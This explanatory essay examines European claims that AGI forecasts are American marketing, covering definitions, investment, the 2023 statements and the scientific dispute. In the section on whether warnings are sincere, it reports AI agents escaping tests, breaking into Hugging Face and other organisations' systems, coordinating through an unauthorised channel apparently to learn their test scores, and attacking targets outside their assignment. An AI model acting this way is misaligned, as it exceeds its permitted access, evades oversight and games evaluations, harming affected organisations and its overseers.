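# European criticism of AGI claims as American hype and marketing

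## AGI claims and the European setting

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. The heads of leading American AI companies have said repeatedly that it may be only a few years away. In early 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that it could arrive as early as 2026. In *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, Barfield (2025) wrote that many academic researchers saw such forecasts as marketing. European journalists, company heads and officials have also reacted this way. Some call AGI talk American salesmanship, and others complain that it distracts from the harm AI already does. The dispute matters in practice because the European Union regulates AI and has to decide which dangers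 its rules should cover.

### What the terms mean

The term AGI is older than the companies that now use it. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do nearly any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind recount this history and concede that people now use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system, and that there is no clear framework for measuring how close anyone is to AGI.

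Two company definitions show how widely the meaning of AGI varies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Burnell and colleagues instead compare AI with human cognition, which they divide into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose testing an AI system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and seeing where the system falls in the human range. The two standards can easily give different results. A system that equalled the median adult in all ten faculties would still perform worse than surgeons, engineers and lawyers at their jobs, while a system with a poor grasp of social situations might outperform people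 at many jobs.

The wording also shifts within each company. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind planned for "Exceptional AGI", which performs as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They were highly uncertain about dates but thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030. The top one per cent of skilled adults is a far higher bar than the middle of the general population, so a forecast for one is weak evidence about the other.

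For several years, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Under a clause in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the two companies needed a test for it. The programmer Simon Willison traced the clause's history (Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to press reports he cites, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 they announced terms that appear to have ended the clause.

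Executives at OpenAI and Microsoft had meanwhile disparaged the idea of AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed a company's claim to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The German outlet heise noted in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) that by April 2026 Altman had published new company principles that put less emphasis on AGI and more on the economic and political effects of existing AI.

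*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has been the one serious attempt at common ground. It proposed to call an AI system AGI once it equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the skill of its thinking. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, and Gary Marcus, an American who has spent years disputing the industry's claims. Their collaboration showed that a believer and a doubter can agree on what they are arguing about, which much of the transatlantic argument has lacked. On the paper's scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. Newer models have since overtaken both.

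Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field, which puts it beyond AGI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but no longer is. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Shah and colleagues classify active loss of control as a form of misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, in which a person gives the harmful instruction. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and energy use.

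### Why the claims sound American

The AGI forecasts that Europeans read are usually about a company in California that is raising money. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States, $20.9 billion in Europe and $12.4 billion in China. California alone took $218 billion, roughly ten times the European total. The gap is widening, since American investment grew by 160% over the previous year and European investment by 7%.

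Most of the Californian money goes to the San Francisco Bay Area. *Global AI funding hits $211 billion in 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that the area received 60% of AI funding worldwide that year, according to the data company Crunchbase and the conference organiser HumanX. Their worldwide total of $211 billion is lower than Stanford HAI's. By his own count in *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026), the technology investor Elad Gil found that the Bay Area has about 91% of the market value of the world's generative AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars.

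Stanford HAI lists 50 notable AI models from the United States for 2025, 30 from China and two from Europe, one French and one British. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a full count. It may also understate Europe's contribution, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but Stanford HAI counts its research under Google when ranking organisations. Still, Europe has few frontier developers of its own. Mistral AI of France had annualised revenue of about $400 million in Stanford HAI's comparison, against $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic.

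The best-known AGI forecasters come from a few companies. Sam Altman leads OpenAI and Dario Amodei leads Anthropic, both of which have their headquarters in San Francisco. Demis Hassabis is the main exception, since he leads Google DeepMind from London, though its parent company is American.

AGI also fits awkwardly into the European approach to regulation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right in itself, and the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 restricts certain fully automated decisions about people. Lawyers in this tradition start from a person whom a system can wrong, such as a job applicant or a welfare claimant. AGI does not yet exist, and a forecast of it involves no particular complainant. But the EU treaties also base environmental policy on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a grave danger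 before the science is settled, and anyone worried about advanced AI can appeal to that principle.

### The two statements of 2023

Two American non-profits brought the subject into politics in the spring of 2023, while EU legislators were still working on the AI Act, a general law on AI.

The first text was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They raised both present and future dangers, asking whether society should let machines flood it with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter has collected 31,810 signatures.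 Elon Musk signed, and the institute promoted the names of Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, his institute in Quebec.

No pause followed, and in 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the earlier letter made headlines but did not affect the industry's pace.

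The second text, a single sentence, came from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco on 30 May 2023. It stated that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explain in the *Statement on AI Risk* that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they kept the text short to make this easier.

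Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's most cited scientists, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed when the organisers announced the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that the negative effects people already feel from AI need attention too, but the sentence that circulated did not include this qualification. It also did not commit the signatories to any action. The March letter had demanded that companies stop. Much of the later suspicion stems from the fact that, in May, the men running three of those companies signed a warning about their own product and went on building it.

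### Three claims that often arrive together

In March 2025 Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made nearly the whole European case to Barfield in a few sentences. He said the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their leaders' warnings amounted to "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it". He thought human intelligence was so outstanding in its diversity and quality that computers would take a long time to match it, if they ever did. He worried far more about harms from existing AI, such as discrimination. These opinions are consistent with each other, but they are separate claims, and proving one would not prove the others.

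The marketing argument is that companies make AGI forecasts and warnings because these bring them money, attention or influence. This is a claim about motives, and it may be true even when a forecast is accurate, since firms also have reason to advertise products that work. Under the Microsoft clause, for example, declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from an obligation. That is a good reason to have outside experts check the declaration, but it doesn't show that the declaration would be false.

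People at San Francisco's AI companies could sincerely believe that AGI is near and still be wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, gave Barfield an explanation for the companies' forecasts other than salesmanship: people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them. Their forecasts would then be too early even if nobody lied.

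According to the distraction argument, talk of AGI or extinction draws attention and political effort away from present harms. Kersting's order of priorities does not establish this. That would take evidence that time spent on the distant danger reduces the time available for the near one. This could happen even if AGI were two years away, and it might not happen even if AGI never came, if legislators could deal with both subjects.

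People hold these views in odd combinations. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, backed the 2025 call on superintelligence but, The Decoder reports, has also warned that inflated expectations could end in a crash like the dot-com one. Yann LeCun, who is French and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, called it "intellectually dishonest" of Amodei to warn about AGI while building towards it. He also considered today's language models a dead end.

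Europeans also disagree with one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees with Kersting about what follows from doubts about AGI. He told Barfield that even if AGI comes much later than Altman and Amodei expect, it would be "the biggest thing that would ever happen", and that people would plan for an event of that size even if the chance of it were modest. Americans make every one of the European criticisms too. More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society based in the United States, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. On the day the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times published *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and asked in the rest of the headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

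## The argument that AGI claims are marketing

Kristian Kersting accused AI companies of exaggerating and, for Barfield, acted out a speech by an imaginary executive. The executive admits that he is afraid of his own technology, says the genie is already out of the bottle, and offers to sacrifice himself by looking after it. He ends by saying, "But then you're dependent on me". Such a warning benefits the company much as a boast would, since both make the product seem powerful to the public.

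### From forecast to public money

Most manufacturers would lose customers by calling their product dangerous. In Exame's Brazilian commentary *Seria o AIpocalipse uma grande campanha de marketing?* (2026), a communications strategist remarks that a carmaker would arouse distrust by admitting that its car might choose its own destination. AI is different because buyers want the ability that the warning describes. A system that could outwit its operators could presumably also draft a contract or find a software bug. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails".

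Speakers are also more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses in their argument, according to studies going back to the 1940s that the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. The effect was greatest with educated or sceptical audiences, a description that fits investors and civil servants.

Barfield notes that AGI predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing hardware and the energy to run it. The prospect of automating most intellectual work might warrant spending on that scale, but sales of office software hardly would. The predictions also attract press coverage, because claims of doom or utopia draw more readers than a description of a useful tool. Governments then summon the manufacturers to explain how to contain the monster, as Exame's commentator puts it, and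 the companies become the official interpreters of the future.

In the last step, governments act as if the forecast were true. European sociologists described this process long before ChatGPT. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente (2006) argued that even before a technology exists, expectations about it attract interest and investment, give projects legitimacy and show people what roles to prepare for. Van Lente had earlier described how a promise becomes a requirement once enough people accept it. Chip makers, for instance, planned their research around the expected doubling of transistor numbers known as Moore's law, which helped bring the doubling about.

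*Talking AI into Being*, by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022), applied this research to AI policy by comparing the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. It found that all four presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, then called for national leadership in response. By putting large sums behind these visions, the governments made them harder to abandon. Bareis, Maximilian Roßmann and Frédérique Bordignon later edited a collection on technology hype and overpromising (2023). The scientists who wrote to European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen similarly accused her of readily taking company forecasts as fact.

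The research only partly supports the last step. Governments published the strategies that Bareis and Katzenbach studied before the AGI companies had much political influence, so they evidently had their own reasons for using grand language about AI, such as rivalry with other states. Not every government accepts the AGI forecast, either. In the prologue to *HispanIA 2040* (2025), the Spanish government's foresight office, the Oficina Nacional de Prospectiva y Estrategia, described AGI as something that Hollywood projects and Silicon Valley promises but that does not exist. It expected no machine to become a "someone" for decades at least. Yet the document's subtitle promised that AI would improve Spain's future, so a government can promote AI heavily without believing in AGI.

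The Moore's law example also suggests that a forecast can be marketing and still turn out to be true. If AGI forecasts bring in money, and the money buys computing power and researchers, the forecasts could become more accurate because people believed them.

### Who makes the argument

Sergio Álvarez-Teleña, a Spanish AI specialist, says in Antena 3's *La lucha entre las empresas de IA por ser las mejores* that he suspects "professional marketing" and sees "a very aggressive campaign" about the dangers of AI. He makes the same charge against employees, who he thinks want followers and hope to become influencers. The British business publication Raconteur ran a similar complaint that every new scare adds another zero to someone's valuation, while runaway costs and brittle infrastructure go largely unchallenged. A campaign of this kind requires people to know they are exaggerating, which outsiders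 can rarely prove.

Albert Sabater, who directs an observatory on the ethics of AI at the University of Girona, thinks the companies want credibility. *Construir credibilidad* (2026), a column in El Periódico, reports his view of Anthropic's call in September 2026 to slow AI development. Sabater sees a story that mixes fear with responsibility and uses "moral panic as a strategy". He says the companies make themselves as credible as possible and then propose regulation that favours them. His last point is the incumbency argument, that talk of extreme risk helps the leading American companies keep competitors out. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has also criticised AGI rhetoric, though he competes with the companies he criticises.

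The French journalist Thibault Prévost focuses more on power than on sales. His book *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) is about why Silicon Valley is, in the words of its subtitle, selling us the apocalypse. Prévost treats the industry's leaders as preachers whose paradise and apocalypse belong to one story, in which only they can save the rest of us. This comparison leaves open whether the leaders believe their own claims.

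In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the British science writer Philip Ball (2026) says he thinks that alarm about AI can work as salesmanship whatever its author intends. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, then put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Ball believes that both men acted in good faith, and he does not think that the warnings are purely cynical marketing. But he objects that journalists didn't ask how Hubinger had reached his figure, which seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air".

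Ball's longer essay for Prospect explains how people could make AGI claims that serve as marketing and still be sincere. He argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. By the myth's logic, if the creators are geniuses, their creation must be dangerous. Ball also applies the marketing argument to the definition of AGI. He writes that its proponents tend to say no when asked whether AGI would have empathy. The remaining abilities are measurable, perhaps achievable and commercially useful, but he considers them meaningless as an account of human general intelligence. His criticism fits definitions that mention only paid work, but Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties includes social cognition, which is hard to explain as a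 commercial choice.

Three Spanish scientists took up the question on 18 September 2026 at a briefing for journalists, which the organisers describe in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026). Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI institute of Spain's national research council, summed up the warnings in one sentence: "There is marketing, there is distraction and there is an attempt to shirk responsibility". He blamed the habit of attributing human abilities to language models, which makes them look autonomous and very powerful to investors and customers. The same habit helps when something goes wrong. In a report by the news agency EFE, El Heraldo's *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial escapar del control humano?*, he says that anyone who describes an AI agent as rebelling is trying to move responsibility away from the company that designed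 it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a journey or running other software.)

Senén Barro, who heads a research centre on intelligent technologies in Santiago de Compostela, saw no basis for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, but he thought AI had become capable and autonomous enough to cause real concern about cybersecurity. He conceded that universities could no longer keep up with the most advanced AI, because public investment had dried up and the companies disclose too little. This weakens the critics' position as well as the companies', because independent scientists cannot show that a particular warning is exaggerated if they can't see what the companies have built.

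Nuria Oliver, director of the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, was the most worried of the three about what AI systems might do. She asked her audience to imagine an agent that needs a lot of electricity and decides to take over the power grid. This closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a machine pursuing a harmless goal destroys everything in its way, and which many critics of the industry treat as science fiction. Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* summarises all three scientists as saying that talk of extinction serves as a smokescreen, but Oliver expects agents to threaten hospitals and power supplies, so she isn't dismissing the danger as publicity. The three do agree about responsibility. When Oliver hears that AI is slipping out of our hands, she asks whose hands people mean, since the companies design the systems.

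### What a company's word is worth

Companies that sell AI have a motive to predict AGI, but their predictions may still be right. The marketing argument is a reason to trust the companies less, and a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much less.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. A company head would announce that it is near with a probability of 90% if this were true and 70% if it were false, because the company benefits either way. In 100 such situations, AGI is near in 20, and the company head announces it in 18 of those. AGI isn't near in the other 80, and the company head announces it in 56 of those. Of the 74 announcements, 18 are correct, or about 24%, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate only from 20% to about 24%.

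A company head's forecast that AGI is close is weak evidence for that claim, but it isn't evidence against it. It would be evidence against the claim only if company heads were more likely to make the forecast when AGI was far off than when it was close. That could happen, since a company on the verge of AGI might keep quiet to avoid alerting rivals and regulators. If a company head would make the forecast with probability 0.5 when AGI was close and 0.7 when it was far off, a listener who had thought it 20% likely that AGI was close should lower that to about 15%. Critics who dismiss the forecast as nonsense because company heads have a motive to make it are assuming some such secrecy, and they seldom argue for it.

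Repetition makes people overrate such statements. If five company heads made the same announcement and a listener treated each as an independent witness, using the odds from the first example, the listener's belief would rise from 20% to about 47%. But the five share an incentive, read one another's forecasts and raise money from the same investors. If all five would make the announcement whenever one did, the other four announcements add no evidence.

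Statements against the speaker's interest deserve far more weight than statements that serve it. Suppose an executive has a 30% chance of making a particular statement if it is true, but only a 5% chance if it is false, because making it loses him sales. A listener who thought the statement 20% likely to be true should consider it 60% likely after hearing him make it. The critics are therefore right to ask about money, but they have to ask about each statement separately.

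### The commercial record

AI companies have commercial motives for making AGI claims. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been considering stock-market listings at valuations of around a trillion dollars. On 29 September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Its valuation in March was $852 billion. Companies seeking such sums need a story about the future because their present profits would not support these valuations.

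Under the former AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Nadella's scorn for AGI milestones therefore deserves as much skepticism as OpenAI's enthusiasm.

Olson's best historical example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI withheld from general release in 2019, saying it was too dangerous. By her account, nothing happened when the company later released it, except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building. The timing fits a commercial motive, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, five months after the announcement. But the harmless outcome does not prove that the caution was fake. OpenAI could not know beforehand how people would use a new kind of text generator, and it released larger versions in stages during the year while it watched for misuse.

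Dario Amodei was one of the researchers behind GPT-2. In April 2026 his company, Anthropic, said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Olson notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, but also that outsiders could not easily judge how much of the warning was scaremongering. Amodei may have kept making similar warnings for seven years because they help sales or because he believes them.

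Forecasts about jobs are easier to check. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said in February that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. Against these forecasts, Olson cites a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, in which 90% of businesses reported that AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. The survey covers only the past, so it does not refute the forecasts, but it does mean that Amodei and Suleyman were predicting a sudden break with what employers had seen so far.

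Dramatic forecasts also help companies to hire. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extinction scenarios science fiction that appeals to "a certain childish style of thinking". In Vanguardia's *Un repaso a los escenarios apocalípticos de la IA*, he says that they tempt the leading laboratories because they help to recruit a certain kind of person. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that optimists about AI choose to work at AI companies. Taken together, these points mean that the marketing argument can hold even if everyone involved is sincere. Companies hire believers, their conviction impresses investors, and the investment pays for more believers, so the industry as a whole selects for whichever beliefs raise the most money.

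### Evidence that the warnings are sincere

Some of the people giving warnings have little to sell. Ball recalls that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton now puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to laSexta's *Los miedos sobre la IA empiezan a hacerse realidad*, which also quotes Bilal Chughtai, a researcher who recently resigned from Google and says he is "extremely worried". Álvarez-Teleña may be right that some employees want an audience, but getting one apparently cost Coxon shares in Anthropic, which was heading for the stock market. NDTV reported in September 2026 that he had left the company before his equity vested.

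Hinton and Coxon may still be wrong. Ball complains that cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's views on machine consciousness, and he thinks working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Those are reasons to doubt Hinton and Coxon's judgement, but they don't address motive, and the resignations count against the marketing argument's account of motive.

The argument also does not easily explain why some companies that profit from AI deny its danger. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that the AGI companies buy, so he should welcome anything that makes AI look powerful. Yet according to OKdiario's *Nuria Oliver, directora de ELLIS Alicante (55 años)*, he called the idea of an AI massacre nonsense. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta spends heavily on AI, opposes a slowdown. If critics attribute both Amodei's warnings and Huang's reassurance to commercial interest,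 that interest does not explain why the two men differ. A defender of the argument could answer that they sell to different customers, or that Anthropic has built its brand on caution. That may be true, but it is a claim about particular companies and would need evidence for each.

Events in the summer of 2026 provided a different kind of evidence. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet in May, and in July they entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI did not stage its incident as a demonstration. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its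 agents were probably responsible, according to the chronology it published in August.

Critics drew other conclusions from the same facts. The American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. The operators could have stopped it at any time had they been paying attention. Oliver refused to call it an incident, saying that when one company's software illegally enters another company's servers, that is a cybercrime. These accusations of negligence are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry invents its dangers, because a company can only be negligent with a system that is capable of harm.

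METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026) of the Hugging Face intrusion. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised, and some 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test would score them. Ball dislikes the corporate vocabulary of the outside report that OpenAI commissioned, such as "coordinators" and "recruiters" for agents. These words do make software sound like employees, but the purpose METR describes is much more modest than a machine uprising.

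In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, conducted before release and with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Members of the public do not use the model without those safeguards. Still, the finding supports OpenAI's warnings about the cyber abilities of its models, and it comes from a government body with no models or shares to sell.

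In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that was only pretending to be afraid would have had little reason to withhold a product from paying customers while its rivals kept releasing theirs.

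OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for the pauses. Its agents had broken into another company's servers, and its lawyers' concern about another break-in may have mattered more than its scientists' fear of extinction. The pauses were also short or, in September, of uncertain length. The $1.4 trillion valuation was reported one day after the shelved model, so the delay had evidently not ended OpenAI's hopes of a higher valuation. On balance, the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes the behaviour of its present agents seriously. They are much weaker evidence that its leaders believe AGI is imminent, because a company would have to restrain agents that break into other people's computers even if AGI were fifty years away.

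### Telling salesmanship from belief

Coxon wrote when he resigned, "This is not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and Exame's commentator likewise grants that the risk may be real and the concern honest, but says the commercial effects remain. Proof of a commercial benefit therefore does not settle what a speaker believes, though some observations would help.

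Share sales may provide the best test of whether AGI claims are marketing. An executive can say almost anything in an interview, but American law makes a company liable for material misstatements in the prospectus it files before selling shares to the public, and the usual legal protection for forward-looking statements does not cover a first listing. If OpenAI or Anthropic lists, readers can compare its prospectus with its executives' speeches. The forecasts in the prospectus will be more revealing than the warnings, which will prove little because lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk. If a company's head predicts AGI within two years but its prospectus describes steady growth in software subscriptions, the company does not appear to be planning for AGI.

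Private conduct is harder to fake than public statements, though outsiders seldom see it. Coxon has claimed that some of his colleagues are buying remote land out of fear, and laSexta repeats the claim, but it is second-hand and could be gossip. If land records confirmed it, the purchases would be stronger evidence of sincerity than any open letter, because people don't usually buy land to raise their employer's valuation. Internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit could also be evidence of sincerity, or of the opposite if staff had discussed timing a safety warning to help a funding round.

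The timing of a public warning is limited evidence of whether it is marketing, because the leading companies raise money so often that almost any statement falls close to a funding round. A researcher would have to collect all the warnings, including those from before a company had anything to sell, and test whether they become more frequent when the company needs money. Hinton's resignation and the GPT-2 episode should both be included.

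The companies' responses to failed forecasts would also help show whether their claims are sincere or marketing. A sincere forecaster would be expected to admit the error and explain what he had misjudged, while a salesman would more likely announce a new date. Suleyman's 18-month forecast ends in August 2027, but Amodei's statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026" cannot be proven wrong, because "could" allows for any outcome.

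In September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Sabater reasonably suspects that such proposals build credibility for the companies. Whether he is right depends largely on the details, such as whether evaluators can publish unfavourable findings without the company's consent. Those findings could hurt sales, so a company that only wanted to appear responsible would try to deny evaluators that right.

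## The scientific dispute over whether human-level AI is near

The marketing argument is about motives, so critics who think the forecasts are wrong also need a scientific case. European critics differ widely in what they rule out. Jobst Landgrebe, who works in Switzerland, and the philosopher Barry Smith say no machine will ever have general intelligence. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest of Radboud University in the Netherlands, with four colleagues, say nobody can feasibly produce a human-like mind by training a program on data. Yann LeCun thinks machines could reach human-level intelligence, but not through language models.

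*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument of an earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith regard human beings as complex systems and think that no model, on a computer or on paper, can capture how such systems behave. An intelligent machine would also have to act in a "non-ergodic" world, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past is not a reliable guide to the future. Their opponents cite theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, and the principle that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject this reply. But people manage in the same unpredictable world with imperfect models of it, and a machine would only have to do about as well as they do to count as AGI.

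### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program could in principle reproduce it. They ask whether an engineer could find that program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw any number of error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, but the finished program must fit within a fixed amount of computer memory. The researchers write situations and behaviours as strings of zeros and ones, and the length of a situation's string, n, measures how complicated the situation is.

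For each situation s, people might show some set of behaviours, Bₛ, out of the much larger set B of all possible behaviours. A program A counts as approximately human-like if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour that a person might show. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. The last term, ε(n), is a small margin, which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them. Guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time could pass. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as the chance of finding one is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues chose this weak requirement deliberately, because if meeting even this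 one is infeasible, building a convincing human mind must be harder still.

They prove it infeasible with a reduction, the standard way to show that a problem is hard. A reduction shows that a fast solution to the new problem would give a fast solution to one already known to be hard. The known problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. A solver receives strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short and efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to say which.

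Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the labelled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour", and the method would return a program. The solver would test this program on fresh samples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beat a coin toss, the labels would have to be predictable. Otherwise, they would almost certainly be unpredictable. This would answer Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

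An "intractable" problem may still be solvable, but no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, given the usual assumption that a class of problems called NP-hard has no fast solutions. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, a computer would take 40 trillion years to finish the second method. Faster machines barely help, because adding ten to n multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand.

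Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They argue that because engineers finish their systems in months or years, the systems must have failed at the learning problem, however fluent they seem. They call these systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing large errors.

### Guerzhoy's objection

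Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof would rule out things that computers already do. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to people. If one replaced human behaviour with the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used for testing image recognition, the same steps would show that no computer can feasibly learn the labels, yet computers have been learning them since 2012. The steps would also rule out the trivial task of learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than mid-grey on average.

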